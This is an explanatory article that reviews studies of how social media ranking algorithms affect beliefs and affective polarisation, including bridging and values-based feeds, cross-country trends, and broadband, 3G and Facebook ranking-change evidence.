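People can feel warmer towards opponents without becoming better informed. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested whether a ranking could improve agreement, accuracy or both. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the experiment. Five hundred Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted for, voted against or ignored 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on the topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

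| Rule for choosing posts | Posts it favoured |
|---|---|
| Random | none in particular |
| Engagement | those with the most reactions of any kind |
| Personalised engagement | those approved by the reader's political side |
| Bridging | those approved by both liberals and conservatives |
| Intelligence | those expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate |

Personalised engagement led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet people rated the posts it promoted as more insightful. This is a problem for any platform that relies on users to report what informs them. Bridging increased agreement on some topics, and the intelligence rule improved accuracy, especially on questions with a factual answer. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that support for both rules was partial and that neither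 was best on every topic.

The personalised rule selected posts that one political side approved of, so it resembles a deliberate echo chamber more than it resembles X's formula, which also rewards angry replies to opponents. The participants also read only three posts and answered immediately afterwards. Identifying which posts make beliefs more accurate requires knowing the right answer, which is possible for a forecast that has since come true or failed, but much harder for a dispute about whether religion does more good than harm.

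### Ranking by the user's own values

A platform could let each user choose a goal instead of setting one for everyone. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built feeds from the same 19 values that Epstein's team used to study X. A language model estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the system multiplies each estimate by the weight the user gives that value. The method resembles X's scoring formula, with values in place of predicted clicks and replies. If a user gives caring a high weight and dominance a negative one, the feed ranks posts about helping neighbours higher and boasts about power lower.

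In one experiment, the researchers took the weights from a questionnaire about people's values. In another, people set the weights with controls and watched their feeds change. Participants then saw their usual feed and the new one without labels. They could identify the one based on their values, but it became harder as they combined more values. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlation 0.06).

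These experiments tested whether people could recognise their values in a feed, but did not measure whether the feed made them less hostile. It might not, because someone who values the security of society could receive a stream of posts about threats from the other party. In the study by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preferences had a similar weakness, and most attacks on the other side stayed in the feed.

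### Every new goal is also a proxy

Critics can object that these rankings only replace one proxy with another. Respectful wording is a proxy for mutual understanding, and a language model's prediction about an average Republican is a proxy for what Republicans think. Such proxies can fail. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team meant to reward nuance, but dropped that measure after finding that it mostly detected long comments. The team also did not systematically check the model's predictions in Diverse Approval against real Democrats and Republicans.

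Choosing a goal also involves a political judgement. A ranking that demotes moral outrage would demote both a false rumour about immigrants and an angry but accurate report of police violence. The bridging formula based on two parties gives no weight to people who belong to neither, and it can hide a minority's complaint because most people on one side would rather not hear it. In Piccardi's study, the software labelled 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds, so even a rule that treats every post alike would affect Republicans' feeds more.

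Researchers have tried to limit these problems. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Piccardi's team moved hostile posts down the feed instead of deleting them because removal might raise concerns about censorship, his colleague Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University. But moving a post down 120 places still hides it from most readers. Giving users control keeps one authority from deciding for everyone, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a platform or government could use the same tool to impose its own values.

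The objection applies equally to engagement, which is also a proxy and in practice favours some values over others. It is therefore more a reason to check what any ranking does to people, and to let outsiders check too, than a reason to keep the current ranking. A new proxy can still be an improvement if its failures are less harmful or easier to notice.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling (automated analysis of a person's behaviour or traits), and must assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. These duties have applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled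 against Meta because Facebook and Instagram did not preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling. The experiments suggest that this right gives people more control but will do little by itself to reduce polarisation, since switching to a chronological feed had no measurable effect on polarisation on Facebook or X. The duty to reduce risks could have more effect, because it can lead platforms to change which posts they promote. But someone would then have to decide which posts are harmful, and the benefit has so far been small. The law doesn't require the alternative feed to be chronological, however. A platform could rank posts by their language or their appeal to both parties without profiling anyone, by giving each post the same score for every reader.

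## Whether feeds explain the wider rise in polarisation

Experiments on feeds estimate how getting one feed instead of another affects a person. They don't measure how much less polarised a country would be if feeds had never existed, which also depends on when hostility rose, how many people use feeds, and what else changed in the same years. Feeds could make their users more hostile and still account for little of a national trend that began before feeds existed, or they could account for much of the trend even though experiments on individual users show no effect.

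### Trends in twelve countries

Americans were growing more hostile to the other party long before social media. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, puts the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other at 27.4 degrees in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. (These figures are higher than those of Iyengar and colleagues, probably because they exclude people who named a party only when pressed.) The gap widened by 0.28 degrees a year before 2000 and 0.93 a year afterwards, so about three-quarters of the rise along this trend line came after 2000. Social media came too late to start the rise. It could have sped it up, but so could anything else that spread after 2000.

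If feeds were the main cause, countries with similar technology should have polarised in similar ways. Boxell and colleagues compared twelve wealthy democracies by combining data from 149 surveys.

| Change in the gap, in degrees per decade | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
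| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarisation rose in six countries and fell in six. In an earlier version covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that causes more distinctive to the United States, such as racial divisions and partisan cable news, fit this pattern better than universal ones such as the internet. In the twelve-country version, voters' polarisation had no clear link with the spread of online news. It was most clearly linked with polarisation among politicians, although voters and politicians may influence each other.

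The last column weakens the case against the internet as an explanation. After 2000 the trend was upward in ten of the twelve countries, and it was higher than before in every country except Switzerland. A shared cause could have pushed all of them in the same direction while national politics determined where each one ended up. But every country except Germany has only three to seven surveys after 2000, and only the American rise is statistically distinguishable from no change.

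### Older Americans

Comparing age groups within one country avoids the problem of differing political systems. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight measures of polarisation into an index. They compared its growth between 1996 and 2016 across groups with different levels of internet use (Brown University, 2017). Polarisation grew more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, on the index and on seven of the eight measures, although the older group was much less likely to use the internet or social media. In the researchers' model, the internet accounts for only a small share of the rise.

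This estimate assumes that going online affects older and younger people about equally. If 90% of young people and 45% of old people use the internet, and it widens the gap by 4 degrees for each young user and 8 for each old user, both groups would become 3.6 degrees more polarised on average. Comparing the groups would then make it look as if the internet had no effect.

Gentzkow acknowledges that social media could matter in other ways. It might polarise the young while something else polarises the old, younger people might influence older ones, or it might change what television broadcasts. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists argue that these differences and spillovers would have to be "quite large" compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause.

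### Could search engines have done the same?

Even if the internet contributed, engagement ranking may not be the part that mattered. Farrell and Shalizi (2024), in *Bias, Skew, and Search Engines Are Sufficient to Explain Online Toxicity*, imagine an internet that stayed as it was around 2012, without feeds that learn from their users. People can publish whatever they like and find what others publish through a search engine that treats links as a sign of quality, as early Google did. They also engage in motivated reasoning, looking mainly for arguments that support what they already want to believe.

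Farrell (2024) describes a feedback loop in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. The more people link to an argument they like, the easier it becomes to find, and the more people then link to it.

In the mathematical version, one dissatisfied person at a time looks for an explanation of what is wrong with the world. With probability ρ (rho) she joins an existing group that shares one, and her chance of choosing a particular group is proportional to its size. Otherwise she starts a group of her own. Once many people have searched, the share of groups that have k members is, for large k, roughly:

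share of groups with k members ∝ k^−(1 + 1/ρ)

A better search engine raises ρ because it makes a satisfying group easier to find, and a higher ρ means more large groups. Among a million searchers, the model produces about one group of at least 1,000 people if ρ is 0.5, but about 50 if ρ is 0.9. Before the web, most people could find like-minded people only nearby. If the million searchers are instead split into a thousand isolated communities of a thousand people each, no group can grow beyond its own community, so dissent stays scattered and some of it cancels out.

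A commenter on the post asked why a plain search engine wouldn't turn up refutations as easily as support. Another suggested that people search with their own side's vocabulary and follow links from sites they already read. The model assumes something like this. Nobody has measured ρ, and although the model explains how large groups with shared beliefs form, it doesn't explain why they would hate each other.

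Farrell accepts that the framework is "severely empirically limited" and that algorithms may have made things worse. An engagement-based feed that introduces people to congenial groups could raise ρ further. Farrell and Shalizi also think that design matters. They cite Wikipedia, where opponents have to argue until they reach a text both can accept, and research finding that its articles are better on average when editors disagree sharply about politics.

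### Broadband before most people had a feed

American data from 2004 and 2008 allow a partial test, because many people had broadband by then but few relied on a social media feed. People with and without broadband also differed in age, income and education, so *The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017) compared states with different laws on laying cables under public land. Looser laws made networks cheaper to build, which attracted more broadband providers to a county. If the laws had no other effect on how voters felt about politicians, any extra hostility in states with looser laws must have come from broadband.

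The researchers matched these laws to surveys of 114,803 people who had rated the presidential candidates. They estimated that if every state had adopted the loosest law, average hostility would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67. On this scale, 0.5 means rating both candidates equally and 1 means the largest possible preference for one's own party's candidate. The increase is equivalent to the gap between the two candidates' ratings on the feeling thermometer widening from 30 degrees to 34.

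By the same estimate, the growth of broadband between 2000 and 2008 raised hostility by about 0.03, or 6 degrees. The American trend line rose by about 7 degrees over those years, so broadband could account for most of the rise. That would contradict the conclusion from the age groups, but the estimate is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate. Estimates based on how hilly a county is, which also affects building costs, are roughly half to two-thirds as large. The trend line also measures feelings about parties, not candidates.

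Lelkes and colleagues found no sign that loose laws were more common in conservative, rich or already polarised states. But the laws predicted the number of providers only moderately well, and the study had only 48 states to compare. Cheaper cable-laying might also have helped partisan television channels reach more homes. If the result is right, it supports Farrell and Shalizi more than critics of feeds, because people with broadband visited partisan news sites about twice as much as people with dial-up, and they could do that without any engagement ranking.

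### Mobile internet

In *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, Melnikov (2023) studied the years when feeds moved onto phones, using Gallup surveys of 1.77 million Americans from 2008 to 2017 and coverage maps of 3G, the first mobile networks suited to browsing. 3G reached different postal districts in different years, so he could compare how opinions changed in places that had just received it and in places that did not yet have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for permanent differences between places and for national events that affect them all equally. It can still give a wrong answer if something else that changes opinions tends to arrive at the same time as 3G.

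After 3G arrived, people became more liberal in Democratic areas and more conservative in strongly Republican counties. The Republican share of the vote for the House of Representatives rose by 4.5 percentage points in Republican-leaning counties and fell by 2.6 in Democratic-leaning ones.

Opinions did not begin to shift before 3G arrived. They would have if 3G had simply gone first to places that were already polarising. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but weren't suited to browsing, did not have this effect. Lightning damages masts and slows construction, so Melnikov also used it to predict where 3G would spread slowly, and obtained similar results. However, lightning is most common in the South-East, so a political trend in that region alone could distort this check.

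The evidence is weaker for Republican areas. When Melnikov followed Republican counties year by year, their residents eventually described themselves as more liberal. He suggests this happened partly because Democrats living there reacted more strongly to 3G, and partly because Republicans' self-descriptions depended on which party was in power. The divergence is clearer in votes and opinions on issues such as abortion and immigration.

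3G polarised mainly older voters, which gives some support to the possibility that the internet affects older people more strongly. The comparison of age groups could have missed this. But 3G gives people access to much more than feeds. People spent more time online and visited more websites, including more misinformation sites in Republican counties and slightly more traditional news in Democratic ones. The study can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of these changes.

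Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Broadband Accountability, Populism, and Misinformation*, also conclude that mobile broadband has widened partisan divides. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that, in established democracies, most studies designed to identify causes report that internet and social media use increases polarisation.

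### Surveys around Facebook's 2018 change

A change to ranking itself is better evidence about feeds. In January 2018, Facebook introduced a ranking change called "Meaningful Social Interactions", which gave much more weight to shares and comments for all users at once. Germano and colleagues compared survey answers from before and after the change in two countries, again using difference-in-differences.

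| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People more exposed to the change | those who used the internet to form political opinions | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | those who did not | users of other social media |
| Period | June 2017 to June 2018 | January 2016 to July 2019 |
| Survey responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| Non-moderate before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Extra rise in the exposed group | 4.6 points (0.10 s.d.) | 7.2 points (0.19 s.d.) |

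"Non-moderate" meant anything beyond centre-left or centre-right in Italy, and "very liberal" or "very conservative" in the United States. In Italy, affective polarisation also rose by about 0.12 standard deviations more in the exposed group. The paper's text gives this as 0.9, which doesn't match its own table.

These effects are larger than most of those in the feed experiments, but other explanations are possible. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues relied on most Italian internet users being on it. The rise in extremism became statistically significant only from the third month after the change, around the time of Italy's general election in March 2018. The Five Star Movement, a party that had organised largely online, won more votes than any other. The election could therefore have affected people who follow politics online differently from other people,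 regardless of Facebook's ranking. The results hold when the interviews from January to March are excluded, but the remaining data still include the months after the election.

In the United States, the researchers had only three surveys from before the change and three from after it, so it is hard to check whether the groups were already drifting apart. A simpler version of the analysis gives a rise of 4.4 points that isn't statistically significant. The makeup of each group may also have changed. If moderates left Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal of March 2018, the remaining users would look more extreme even if nobody's views had changed.

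### How both groups can shift without differing

Experiments that randomly assign feeds avoid most of these problems, but they can miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose that the gap between people's ratings of the two parties depends only on how many people in the country have an engagement-based feed, because politicians and journalists become harsher to suit it:

gap = 40 + 6 × (share of people with an engagement-based feed)

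A person's own feed doesn't appear in the formula. She hears the harsher politicians on television and from her relatives whichever feed she has.

| Share of people with an engagement-based feed | Gap among people who have it | Gap among people with a chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40.0 | – |
| 50% | 43.0 | 43.0 | 0 |
| 99% | 45.9 | 45.9 | 0 |

The bottom row applies to an experiment that gives 1% of people a chronological feed. The experiment correctly shows that switching one person's feed makes no difference, even though the original feed has made everyone about 6 degrees more polarised. A larger sample would estimate the zero effect more precisely but would still not detect the 6-degree rise.

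Real experiments change only some people's feeds, so they can miss the effects feeds have on society as a whole. Their control groups live in the same society as the people whose feeds change, and a few new feeds give posters no reason to change what they post. The experiments are also short, while opinions may take years to follow a change in what people read.

Spillovers also affect comparisons of survey groups. If Facebook's new ranking made Italian newspapers and television more extreme, it also affected people who got their political news from them. The difference between the groups would then understate the total effect, so Germano and colleagues say their estimates would be a lower bound.

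Spillovers can also work in the opposite direction. Melnikov found that when 3G arrived in Republican districts whose neighbours read a lot of misinformation, residents became more liberal, possibly as a backlash. In that case, an experiment on individuals could overstate the effect on society as a whole.

The limits of experiments therefore aren't evidence that feeds have a large collective effect. If the 6 in the formula were 0 or −6, the experiment would still find no difference. A claim that the number is large needs other evidence, and researchers could test its predictions. If it is true, people who never use social media should become more hostile in places where most of their neighbours use it. A platform could check this by introducing a new ranking in randomly chosen cities, then surveying all residents and recording what local politicians post. This would miss effects that spread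 through national media, so researchers would also have to compare whole countries. A large collective effect would have to be consistent with the trend in Germany, where hostility between parties has fallen since 2000 even though people use many of the same platforms as Americans.
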